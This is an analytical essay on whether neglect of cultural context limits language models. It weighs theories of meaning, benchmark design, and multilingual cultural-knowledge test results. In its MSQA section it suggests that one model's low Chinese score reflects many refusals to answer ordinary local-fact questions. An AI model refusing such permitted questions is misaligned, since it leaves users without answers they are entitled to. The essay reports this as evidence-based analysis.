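# Cultural context in language technology: whether ignoring it limits models, and what partnership with cultural custodians would change

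## The claim and the terms it depends on

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to process and produce human language. Its best-known products are large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. Most of that text comes from the web, where English is heavily overrepresented relative to its share of the world's speakers. People in many countries use the same few models, so it matters whether they can handle customs, institutions and manners of speech that are thinly covered in their training data. Researchers broadly agree that performance is uneven, but they disagree about the cause. Some attribute it to a shortage of text from particular communities, others to the habit of treating language as data at all.

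### The 2024 claim

*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) makes a strong version of the second claim. Seven of its fifteen authors work at Google Research, three at the research firm Navanti, and five at universities in Namibia and the United States. It is a position paper and reports no experiment. Most of it concerns the ethics of collecting language data outside rich countries, and it ends with twelve recommendations. The claim about what models can do takes up part of one sentence, in a section on language and culture. Smart and colleagues write that current NLP practice ignores the role of culture in language, which "necessarily limits the capabilities of models" and is also "a form of epistemic laziness". They conclude that technologists "ought to partner with cultural custodians or other experts". A cultural custodian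 is a person or body, such as an elder or a language authority, that a community recognises as keeping and passing on its language and practices.

The passage contains four statements:

- NLP practice ignores culture.
- Ignoring culture necessarily limits what models can do.
- Ignoring culture is epistemic laziness.
- Technologists ought to work with cultural custodians.

Three of these concern facts or blame, while the call for partnership is advice. That advice could be sound even if ignoring culture did not limit models, because a community may have a right to decide how outsiders use its language. It could also fail where models are limited, if custodians' knowledge is lost when it is converted into training data. Smart and colleagues give "more understanding" as the purpose of partnership and do not promise better performance.

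The charge of laziness also doesn't depend on how well a model performs. The phrase comes from the philosopher José Medina, who uses it for the habit, among people in secure positions, of not finding out what they don't need to know. A company's engineers could build a model that works well in Hausa without ever consulting a Hausa speaker, and the charge would still apply to them.

NLP research has changed quickly and no longer ignores culture. In *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for the words "culture" and "cultural" and found more than 700 papers from the previous two years. A paper can use either word in passing, but they also read and classified over 375 papers that set out to measure or improve how systems handle culture. The claim that NLP ignores culture is more accurate as a description of how people build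 systems. On cultural knowledge alone, Chakraborty and colleagues counted more than 100 new datasets but fewer than 20 contributions that improved a system. How far the large commercial developers attend to culture is harder to establish, because they publish little about what goes into their training data.

The section where Smart and colleagues make their remaining claim, about capability, includes no test of any capability. The only empirical study it cites, by Johnson and colleagues, examines the values in the output of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Elsewhere, Smart and colleagues note that models generally perform poorly in languages with little digital text, and that 93% of GPT-3's training data was English. A shortage of data is a simpler explanation than a neglect of culture, and it fits both observations at least as well.

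The word "capabilities" is also very broad. The claim is worth testing for tasks where culture plainly affects the answer, but it is implausible if it includes arithmetic or programming. Chakraborty and colleagues sort the culture-dependent tasks into nine kinds, including translation, factual knowledge, agreement with a group's values, and avoiding what a particular group would find harmful. A model may do well at one kind and badly at another.

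### How developers train a language model

Training begins with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are random. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, a stage they call pretraining. Barolo (2026) reports in *From Tokens To Agents* that Dolma, an openly published collection, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of which come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages.

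The product is a base model, which continues text fluently but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, does not yet suit most practical uses. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good answers. Next, people compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would like better. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model rates its answers higher.

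Culture enters pretraining through the text. Barolo points out that patterns common in the data become common in the output, while rare ones stay rare. Culture enters the later stage through the people who write the example answers and judge the results. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that in the work it cites for this method, the labellers were a narrow group and the data was almost entirely in English.

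Training a model on web text does not filter out culture. The web's recipes, sermons, quarrels and wedding advice were written by people for their own purposes, and a model trained on them picks up a good deal about how people live, even if its developers never thought about culture. The inference that models lack culture because developers ignore it therefore needs an argument. The most promising one concerns what happens to language as it is turned into training data.

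### What training data leaves out

Smart and colleagues say that the implicit theory of NLP equates language with decontextualised data, meaning text or speech that people store and use without a record of who said it, to whom, where and under what norms. For example, "You must come to dinner some time" is an invitation between some speakers, but between others it is a polite way to end a conversation. A file that holds only the words does not show which the speaker meant.

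A list of what such files usually lack already exists. Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021), in *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, ask anyone who publishes a dataset to describe the following:

- the variety of the language, down to regional and social dialect;
- the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, class and first language;
- the time and place of the exchange, its intended audience, and whether the speech was spontaneous or scripted;
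- anything the speakers could see or were doing at the time, such as a photograph in front of them or a game in progress;
- the people who labelled the data, since their own background affects how they read it.

Further detail about the cultural setting appears on their list too, marked "optional".

Turning speech into writing removes more information. Smart and colleagues report that about 80% of African languages use tone, yet NLP has paid it little attention. They add that the written form of Khoisan languages does not always show how people pronounce the words.

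Some context survives in the text itself. A model processes each word in relation to the words around it, and a long article often makes its own setting clear. Developers can also restore some context by adding each document's source, which standard pretraining leaves out. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a model with 1.6 billion parameters, given each document's web address before its text, matched a standard model after training on 33% less data.

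Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tried the same remedy on local facts. They trained models from scratch on English-language news. Some models were trained with each article's web address, country and continent written above it, and others, otherwise identical, with the article alone. The test questions had answers that change with the country, such as which agency publishes the census. Each question was asked once for each of two countries, and the country was always given. They measured how often a model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. Training on labelled articles raised that rate from 6.0% to 7.8% at one billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% at three billion.

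Removing the source does make a model worse, and a few written words recover part of the loss. The gain is small, though, and tripling the size of the model without labels improved it much more. A country label also gives very little context, and the experiment did not test the effect of knowing who was speaking to whom, which the dinner invitation example depends on.

### Benchmarks and cultural proxies

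Most of the evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use as a proxy for an ability they cannot observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a well-known test of mathematical reasoning that uses word problems from school mathematics and counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the correct one. The score is useful only to the extent that success on these problems reflects reasoning in general, a property that psychologists call construct validity.

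That link is often weak. Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. The scoring of 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, which suits arithmetic better than manners, where several answers can be right. Smart and colleagues list five ways to say goodbye in Oshiwambo, a language of northern Namibia and southern Angola; an answer key with only one of them would mark the other four wrong.

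Culture is hard to measure, partly because it is hard to define. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2025), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, offer a working definition of culture as the shared ideas, language and social practices that arise and change as people in a society interact. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined it. The papers relied on cultural proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for culture. Some proxies pick out a group of people. Region was used in 37 papers, language in 35 and both in 17. Other proxies pick out a part of life, such as food, kinship terms or values. A typical study combines the two kinds, for example with questions about one country's festivals.

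Adilazuarda and colleagues defend the use of proxies as sensible, because nobody can measure culture directly. But proxies lose detail. Liu and colleagues mention that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a test with a single Chinese answer would be wrong for many Chinese people. Adilazuarda and colleagues also observe that the choice of proxies follows Western debates about diversity and tends to miss divisions such as caste.

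Language is a particularly tempting proxy for culture, but a risky one. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, draws on over 50 papers to argue that a model can be fluent in a language and still mishandle the norms of the people who speak it. A benchmark built on proxies can show that a model lacks particular facts or misjudges particular situations, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model understands the culture, because the benchmark doesn't test what the proxies omit.

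### Three senses of "limited"

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. But when Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, without mentioning any country, it answered "orange" (*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*). Quite different shortcomings could lead a model to this wrong answer.

**Missing knowledge.** The model may never have learned that Japanese pumpkins are green, perhaps because the fact was rare in its training text. More or better-chosen text should fix this.

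The model may have learned the fact and still give the American answer, because a question in Japanese is not enough to make it use that fact. This is a failure of cultural localisation, which means fitting an answer to the culture of the person asking. Training on more articles about Japanese vegetables would do little to fix it, but a clearer prompt might help, as might training that rewards attention to cues such as the language of the question.

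The limit may be one of principle, meaning that no amount of text could remove the shortfall. A possible example is whether a neighbour's gift of a pumpkin calls for a gift in return, and how soon, in a place where people learn this by living there and never put it into words. Colour is a weaker example because one sentence can state it.

The word "necessarily" is fully justified only if the limit is one of principle. Missing or unused knowledge would support a weaker claim, that models built without attention to culture often fall short and that developers could do something about it. These three kinds of limit require different evidence.

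| Sense of "limited" | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model fails even when the question names Japan, and succeeds after training on text that contains the fact | The model answers correctly as soon as the question names Japan |
| Unused knowledge | The model answers correctly when the question names Japan, and wrongly when only the language points there | Naming the country makes no difference |
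| Limit in principle | Local people agree on the answers, and models still fail after large increases in relevant text and in model size | A model trained only on text matches local people on a task that supposedly requires lived experience |

Some of this evidence is easy to misread because a model can guess correctly without knowing the culture. If a question offers only "orange" and "green", the mention of Japan may prompt the model to pick whichever answer seems less American. Open questions guard against this misreading, as do questions whose local answer is unsurprising.

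A limit in principle is the hardest of the three to establish by experiment. However many times models fail, one trained on more text might succeed, so the case for such a limit has to rest partly on a theory of what language is and how people come to understand it. Success can also be disputed by anyone who holds that producing the right words is not the same as understanding. A limit on what can be learned from text also may not apply to models that train on images, sound and video too, as many now do.

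## Arguments from the theory of language

The word "necessarily" has to rest on a theory of language, and Smart and colleagues draw theirs from linguistics, anthropology and Indigenous philosophy. Put in order, their argument runs like this:

1. Language and culture create each other, so nobody can fully learn one without the other.
2. What an utterance means depends on who says it, to whom, where, and how those people are related.
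3. Training data keeps the words and drops most of the rest.
4. A model trained on such data therefore cannot learn everything the words meant.

Datasets leave out most of the setting in which language is used. The dispute is over how closely language and culture depend on each other and how much of the missing setting a model can infer from the words.

Smart and colleagues take their view of meaning from the philosopher Brian Burkhart, who writes that "Meaning does not happen in disembodied, delocalized texts." Western thought, on this view, treats knowledge as the same everywhere. Many Indigenous philosophies instead tie meaning to particular land and to people's relations with it.

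Bird (2024), in *Must NLP be Extractive?*, gives an example from Kunwinjku, a language with about 2,000 speakers in northern Australia. Bird, a computational linguist, once asked a local ranger to come and do some "language work", using the word *durkmiri*, and the other rangers burst out laughing. *Durkmiri* is ceremonial labour that honours ancestors and carries obligations to kin. It can extend to physical labour, but not to drawing in notebooks and drinking tea. A model that relied on a dictionary translating *durkmiri* as "work" would make the same mistake. But a model could learn the difference from Bird's explanation, which takes only a few sentences of English.

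### Where culture enters language

*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) divides the influence of culture into four dimensions. The first, form and style, is how people phrase things. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, but an English speaker would find that rude and ask a question instead. The second, common ground, is the knowledge and categories that people assume others share. A Danish *kop* may be a cup or a mug, and a translator may have to see it to know which. In one dataset, about a quarter of the concepts from a sample of non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a standard database of English word meanings.

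Aboutness is what people care to talk about. NLP researchers often test software on beer reviews, which mean little in a culture where nobody drinks beer. The last dimension, objectives or values, covers what people want, including what they want from technology. For example, developers design summarisation software to produce brief text, but the aim of brevity is a cultural assumption.

People can describe differences of phrasing, category and topic in writing, as Hershcovich and colleagues do. A model that gets these differences wrong either lacks knowledge or fails to use it. Values raise a further problem, because no amount of Danish text can determine what a summary is for. Somebody has to decide that, and the case for letting users decide doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

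Hershcovich and colleagues also warn against treating language and culture as interchangeable. English speakers belong to many cultures, while people in the Nordic countries speak several languages but share much of one culture.

Four dimensions still leave culture looking like a fixed possession of a group. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, object to that picture. They turn to sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to place themselves and others socially, and take five principles from it:

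- Emergence: identity arises in interaction and does not simply exist beforehand.
- Positionality: a person has a nationality, a place in local groups, and a passing role in each conversation.
- Indexicality: ways of speaking point to social meanings, as "pop" for a fizzy drink points to the American Midwest.
- Relationality: an identity gets its meaning from its likeness to and contrast with others.
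- Partialness: every account of a culture is incomplete, because whoever gives it has a position too.

One of their examples is an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at. The other tells her not to speak to her in Spanish because the first girl's Spanish isn't good enough. They are arguing about who counts as Mexican, and a translation could get every word right without conveying that. The ethnographer who recorded the exchange could interpret it because she also knew the girls' posture, make-up and friendships.

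Zhou and colleagues use indexicality to criticise projects that mine the web for cultural facts, such as "people in the Midwest say 'pop'". Such statements record what people say about a group, which is how the linguist William Labov defined a stereotype. The projects therefore miss habits that nobody remarks on. People can also keep repeating a remark after the habit behind it has changed. For example, the popular image of an unpretentious Pittsburgher grew out of the city's immigrant working class, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

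This objection is strong against lists of mined facts but weaker against language models, which also train on text by Midwesterners who write "pop" while talking about lunch. A model can learn the association between the word and the region from such use, without anyone stating it, as long as something in the text indicates where the writer lives.

Zhou and colleagues argue that full cultural competence is a long way off and that much current work would be better described as localisation, the software industry's practice of adapting a product for particular users. Developers first state what the product does and whom it serves, then find out which cultural differences matter for that use. A recipe app might need local substitutes for ingredients, while for a healthcare chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. Localisation is broader than fitting a single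 answer to the person asking, because developers also explicitly choose an audience. It also makes failures easier to identify. If a shopping agent buys food that breaks its user's religious dietary laws, the developer can detect and correct the error, so it is not inevitable.

### Five ways to say goodbye

A model can also appear limited because of how researchers score it. For example, Smart and colleagues list five Oshiwambo farewells, including *Kala po nawa* and *Enda po nawa*. If a test asks for a farewell but accepts only *Kala po nawa*, a model that knows all five and uses them equally often has an expected score of 20%, while a model that knows only *Kala po nawa* will score 100%.

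| Farewells the test accepts | Model that uses all five evenly | Model that only uses *Kala po nawa* |
|---|---|---|
| *Kala po nawa* only | 20% | 100% |
| *Enda po nawa* only | 20% | 0% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The models are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the answer key. With a single accepted answer, the model with the richer vocabulary never scores above 20%, and the other model's score depends on which phrase the test's author picked. The first model loses 80 points because the measure is flawed.

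An answer key that accepts too many answers can also give misleading scores. Suppose five greetings each suit a different occasion, and the occasions are equally common. A key that accepted all five would give full marks to a model that chose among them at random, although its choice would suit the occasion only one time in five. Smart and colleagues present the Oshiwambo farewells as different ways to say the same thing, so accepting all five is fair. When the right choice depends on the occasion, the question has to describe it.

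### How much culture a language carries

The linguist John McWhorter, whom Smart and colleagues cite as a dissenter, doubts that language shapes culture much. In *The Language Hoax* (2014), he attacks the idea, associated with Benjamin Whorf, that the structure of a language determines how its speakers see the world. He told Publishers Weekly that people get their particular view of the world from their culture, not from the structure of their language. He accepted that experiments find effects of language on thought, but called the effects very small and the experiments artificial.

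McWhorter also objects to overstating culture's influence on language. Christianity Today's *Language in the Wild* recalls his complaint that the linguist Daniel Everett stressed this influence so heavily that he misrepresented what languages are. A Times Higher Education review of *The Language Hoax* describes a more modest idea called "thinking for speaking", in which languages make different demands on people while they talk, without giving them different worldviews. These demands leave traces in people's writing that a model can learn.

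If McWhorter is right, the first step of Smart and colleagues' argument is too strong, because a model could learn a language without learning the culture. But that would also support their practical advice, since developers who want a model to have cultural knowledge would need to attend to it separately.

### Whether text can teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the more radical argument that no amount of text can teach a model what words mean. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people use them to communicate, and understanding as getting from the expression to the intent. A system that learns only to predict strings receives the expressions but never the intents, so it has no way to learn how they pair up.

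Their illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

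Bender and Koller think the octopus could keep up the daily chat because such talk has a mainly social function and only needs to be coherent. It could not help an islander fend off a bear. Cultural norms matter a great deal in social talk such as greetings, thanks and polite refusals, so the thought experiment supports a cultural limit less strongly than it first appears to. But the octopus would learn only the manners of the two islanders, and to learn other people's it would have to listen to their conversations too.

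Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning lies largely in its role among other concepts rather than in the things it refers to. "Justice" refers to no object. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass, or exist only online, and still be a stamp, because people pay for it so that someone will deliver a letter. On this view, text is full of evidence about such roles.

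Piantadosi and Hill compare learning from text to working out gravity from the moon's movements. Text is a reduced record of human thought, but mathematicians have shown that a one-dimensional record is sometimes enough to reconstruct a system with many dimensions. The comparison shows that intuition is a poor guide to what text cannot teach, but because such reconstruction is only sometimes possible, it leaves open how much text does teach. Piantadosi and Hill also say that models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words.

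Later findings favour them on physical objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that researchers can map what one model learns about words from text onto what another learns from images, accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept.

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend models differently. They imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano. It does because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The text that models train on has the same history, so their words may refer too. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this conclusion, arguing that a speaker's intentions still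 help determine what a word refers to.

Researchers have not settled whether a model trained only on text can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of NLP researchers agreed that such a model could, in some non-trivial sense.

Whether a model's words refer matters less for culture than the attention to the question suggests. Luke refers to Peano and is still wrong about him, and a model could likewise refer to *durkmiri* and misuse the word. A culturally capable model has to choose the word, gift or farewell that local people would accept. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, its chances of doing so depend on how much of a concept's role people have written down. People have written far more about Japanese gifts than about Kunwinjku ceremony, so a model's difficulty with the ceremony would be a lack of knowledge.

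Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests. They apply it only to models trained on form alone, and accept that a model could learn meaning from other data to the extent that the data represents people's intents. Developers now train models on human preferences and often on images, so the strict argument no longer covers the products people use. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that a model has passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

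### A proof about missing context

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, offer a proof that works whatever theory of reference is correct. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends and U the utterance. C is the context, which includes everything else, from the speakers' identities to what they said earlier. The quantity H(M | U) measures how much uncertainty about the meaning remains for someone who has only the words. It has two parts:

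H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when both the words and the context are known. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the words leave and the context removes. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the sum of the two limits how often any system can recover the meaning from the words alone, no matter how much text it trained on.

Suppose, for example, that half the people who say "You must come to dinner some time" mean it, and that anyone who knows the speakers can tell which half. The words alone leave one bit of uncertainty about whether the speaker means it, and the context removes it. A system given only the sentence can be right no more than half the time, while one that also has the context can be right every time.

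Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on Mandarin, where speakers often drop pronouns that are obvious from the situation. They used about 905,000 short lines of television subtitles, 20.3% of which had a dropped pronoun, and trained classifiers to identify the pronoun from the internal states of six models. A crude rule, which copies the pronoun if present and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. The models did not do much better, and the theoretical ceiling was about 94%. Most lines are easy because the pronoun is visible. If every such line counts as correct, the crude rule gets about a quarter of the remaining lines right, and the ceiling allows about two thirds. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell expect stronger models to come closer to the ceiling.

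The limit applies to people too. A Mandarin speaker who reads one subtitle without watching the programme has the same information as the model. So the proof supports Smart and colleagues' complaint about decontextualised data, but the limit comes from the missing context rather than the kind of system reading the message. Context can also be provided as text. In the dinner example, a sentence about how the two speakers know each other might be enough, and a model trained only on text could use it.

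Some context may be hard to put into words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examines concepts that one model fails to convey to another in words, even with optimised messages. It identifies 65, most of which concern who wrote a text and for whom. The paper links them to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, which people have by belonging to a society. Smart and colleagues say NLP discards this kind of context.

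But models can learn things that people cannot explain. Few people can state the rules of their own grammar, yet models have learned a great deal of grammar from text that almost never states those rules. Tacit knowledge would be out of reach only if it left no usable trace in what people write. Norms about gifts, for instance, leave traces in thank-you notes, complaints and letters to advice columns.

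### What remains of "necessarily"

In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (October 2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that dates from 1991. Mathematicians' culture influences their notation and their choice of problems, but the proof is valid regardless of the reader's culture, and advice from a cultural custodian could not have made it more valid. The claim that ignoring culture necessarily limits models can therefore hold only for tasks whose right answer depends on culture.

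For those tasks, "necessarily" could mean that a model without the relevant context will make mistakes that the context would have prevented. Cheng and Cotterell's proof supports this reading wherever the words leave doubt that the context would remove, which gives developers a good reason to record context. "Necessarily" could also mean a limit in principle, but the arguments so far don't establish one, because people write down a great deal of context and models can infer more.

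The case for cultural context looks stronger for unwritten languages. Bird counts about 500 languages with standard spelling and a role in institutions such as schools, and about 6,500 that are mainly oral. In Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people, Bird made one hour and 41 minutes of recordings of eight Kunwinjku speakers giving a guided tour of the same 18 places. Bird writes that the recordings make sense only to someone standing in the right spot. They are deliberately incomplete, so that newcomers have to ask local people for the rest.

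Even so, text could in principle convey what the guides know. Bird transcribed the tours and suggests adding photographs and satellite positions. Enough transcripts, with descriptions of each place, would teach a model part of what the guides know, though Bird would object that this defeats the purpose of the tours. Oral knowledge is a severe and perhaps permanent gap in what models know, because hardly anyone has written it down and some communities may not allow it.

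Some knowledge is also missing because rules restrict who may know it. Bird asked the guides not to disclose anything secret, and a senior elder approved the route. A model could learn the secrets if someone published them, so this is not a limit in principle either. A partnership with custodians would probably leave this gap in place, since keeping such knowledge restricted can be part of a custodian's job.

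The strongest argument for a limit in principle concerns the speaker's social position. Zhou and colleagues discuss a podcast script, generated by a Google product, in which a host mentions the old films that "your grandma might watch". A human presenter who said this would be drawing on personal experience and building rapport. A model has no grandmother, and the remark fails once listeners know that a model produced it. In Kabulwarnamyo, a local family had adopted Bird, so everyone there knew how they were related to Bird and which terms of address to use. A model trained on everything written about Kunwinjku kinship might explain those terms correctly, but it would not be related to anyone.

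## Tests of cultural knowledge and judgement

Benchmarks can measure what models have learned from text so far, but the source of the questions matters a great deal. Researchers write a translated benchmark in one language, usually English, and then put it into others, while a natively sourced benchmark starts from local material in the local language. A model can answer translated chemistry questions in Thai while knowing very little about Thailand, so the evidence on local knowledge has to come mainly from natively sourced tests.

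### Local facts in eleven languages

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption that a model which speaks a language well also understands its culture. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions from encyclopedias, official archives, folklore sites, forums and other local sources. The languages are English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish. Each question has one short answer that does not change over time. One Malay question is about funerals among the Murut Kolor, a people of Borneo, and how many times a particular gong sounds at the end for a man and for a woman.

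In July 2026 Chen and colleagues reported results for 21 models. Each model answered every question five times, in the question's language and without multiple-choice options. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the models tested, checked whether each response contained the reference answer. Human annotators agreed with 98% of its verdicts on a sample of 600 responses, and it was no less accurate when grading its own answers.

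The main score, F, combines two percentages: the share of all questions that a model got right, and the share it got right among those it attempted. F is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

F = right answers / (questions attempted + half of the questions left unanswered)

Out of every 100 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.5 right and 21.7 wrong, and gave no definite answer to 38.8. The F score counts each unanswered question as half a wrong answer, so the model scored 39.5 / (61.2 + 19.4), or 49.0%. If it had answered the remaining questions wrongly, it would have scored 39.5%.

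| Model | Right | Wrong | No definite answer | F, all | F, English | F, French | F, Chinese | F, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 29.6 | 2.6 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 55.6 | 58.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 34.1 | 17.8 | 52.8 | 62.1 | 67.8 | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 49.0 | 58.4 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 42.0 |
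| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 43.6 | 53.3 | 3.1 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 55.7 | 27.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models' fluency hides large gaps in their cultural knowledge, and that the gaps are larger where a model probably saw less local text in training, a pattern they call the locality effect. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores no longer describe the best available systems, but the pattern could well persist.

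The overall level of the scores is not very informative, because the question writers aimed for difficulty. They ran each question five times through GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, and reviewers rechecked those that the models got right more than three times. The reviewers could revise the question, replace it or reclassify it as easier. A test built this way will produce low scores whatever its subject. The screening may also favour Gemini and Claude, because their developers made none of the three models used.

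The questions also vary in difficulty between languages. GPT-5.5 did worse on the English questions than on the French, Russian, Korean and Portuguese ones, although English probably dominates its training data. The most likely explanation is that the English questions were harder. One asks which symbol a British pottery added to its maker's mark in 1947. Chen and colleagues note that the Thai and Portuguese sets tend to be easy and the Japanese set tends to be hard. Comparing one model's scores across languages is therefore unreliable.

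Comparing two models on the same questions is safer and gives better evidence for a locality effect. GPT-5.5 beat Doubao, a Chinese model, by 20 points in Japanese but lost to it by 11 in Chinese. Difficult questions alone would not reverse the order. A small experiment on the 84 French questions gave a similar result. CroissantLLM, which its developers trained with an emphasis on French, got 11 right, while a general multilingual model of the same size got three. These two models also differ in other ways, and 84 questions is a small sample, but both comparisons suggest that models do better on questions about a place when they have been trained on more text from it.

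Claude Opus 4.7's F score of 11.3 on Chinese probably reflects refusals to answer rather than a lack of knowledge. Its predecessor scored 43.9 on the same questions, and the newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge of China while improving in Korean, Indonesian and Portuguese. Its scores fell most in Chinese, Thai and Russian, which together account for 337 questions, and it gave no definite answer to about 413 questions overall. Chen and colleagues report only F for each language, so it is uncertain how much refusals lowered these scores. When Opus 4.7 did answer, it was right 64.5% of the time, against 56.1% for GPT-5.5. Someone planning a funeral might reasonably prefer the model that answers less often but is more often right when it does, despite its lower F score.

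Answer keys contain mistakes as well. Chen and colleagues print an example question about when Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, with 1916 as the reference answer. The right year is 1815. If the error is also in the dataset, every model that answered correctly was marked wrong.

### Confidence, search and translation

Chen and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Most models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they reported confidence above 90. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The smallest average gap was 34 points, for a version of GPT-5.2. The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 39.

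A user who relied on these ratings would often be misled. But the screening makes the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because it tends to remove questions that models get right and keep those they get wrong, including confident errors. The experiment also did not compare these questions with equally hard ones on other subjects, so it does not show that models are more overconfident about culture than about, say, chemistry.

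Web search improved scores only slightly, although it should help if a model merely lacks a fact. GPT-5.2 and one version of Doubao gained four to five points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index local sources poorly and that models do not always use the results well. They tried only one search system and could not connect Gemini to it, so a better search tool might help more.

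They also checked whether MSQA mainly tests knowledge of the English-language web. They found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, or 4.7%. The audit could have missed sources, but its result makes it unlikely that models could answer most of the questions simply by recalling English pages. Even so, translating the questions into English raised the score in one experiment from 21.1 to 25.5, about as much as searching did, which hints that the model had learned some of the missing answers but could retrieve them less easily in the local language.

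### Whether a translated test can stand in

Writing local questions is slow, so developers often machine-translate an English benchmark instead. A common choice is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined whether translated tests are an adequate substitute. They gave 29 models both translated MMLU and natively sourced tests, in seven pairings across Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian.

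They first compared the two tests' rankings of the models using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that the tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.89 means the tests agree on about 19 pairs in 20, and 0.51 means they agree on about three in four.

| Natively sourced test | Content | Rank agreement with translated MMLU | Evidence that the translated score adds information |
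|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and professional licensing exams | 0.89 | Robust |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 0.88 | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Local exams | 0.87 | Robust |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Public broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | Robust |
| DanishCitizenTest | Citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | Marginal |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Local exams | 0.72 | Marginal |
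| SwedishFacts | Swedish people and events | 0.51 | Not significant |

High agreement between local and translated test scores can be misleading, because large models beat small ones on almost any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's local score from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then added its translated MMLU score to see whether the prediction improved. The translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation between models on Skolprov but made no significant difference on SwedishFacts (p = 0.242).

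SwedishFacts was also the only test without multiple-choice options, so the weak result could come from the format, the local content or both. The lack of a significant result doesn't show that the translated score had no predictive value, because the estimate was based on only 29 models and was imprecise. When Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for scores on English MMLU, the evidence leaned slightly towards a positive effect. The translated score did help to predict how models performed on the Norwegian quiz, which covers local culture and current affairs, so local content doesn't always make a translated test uninformative.

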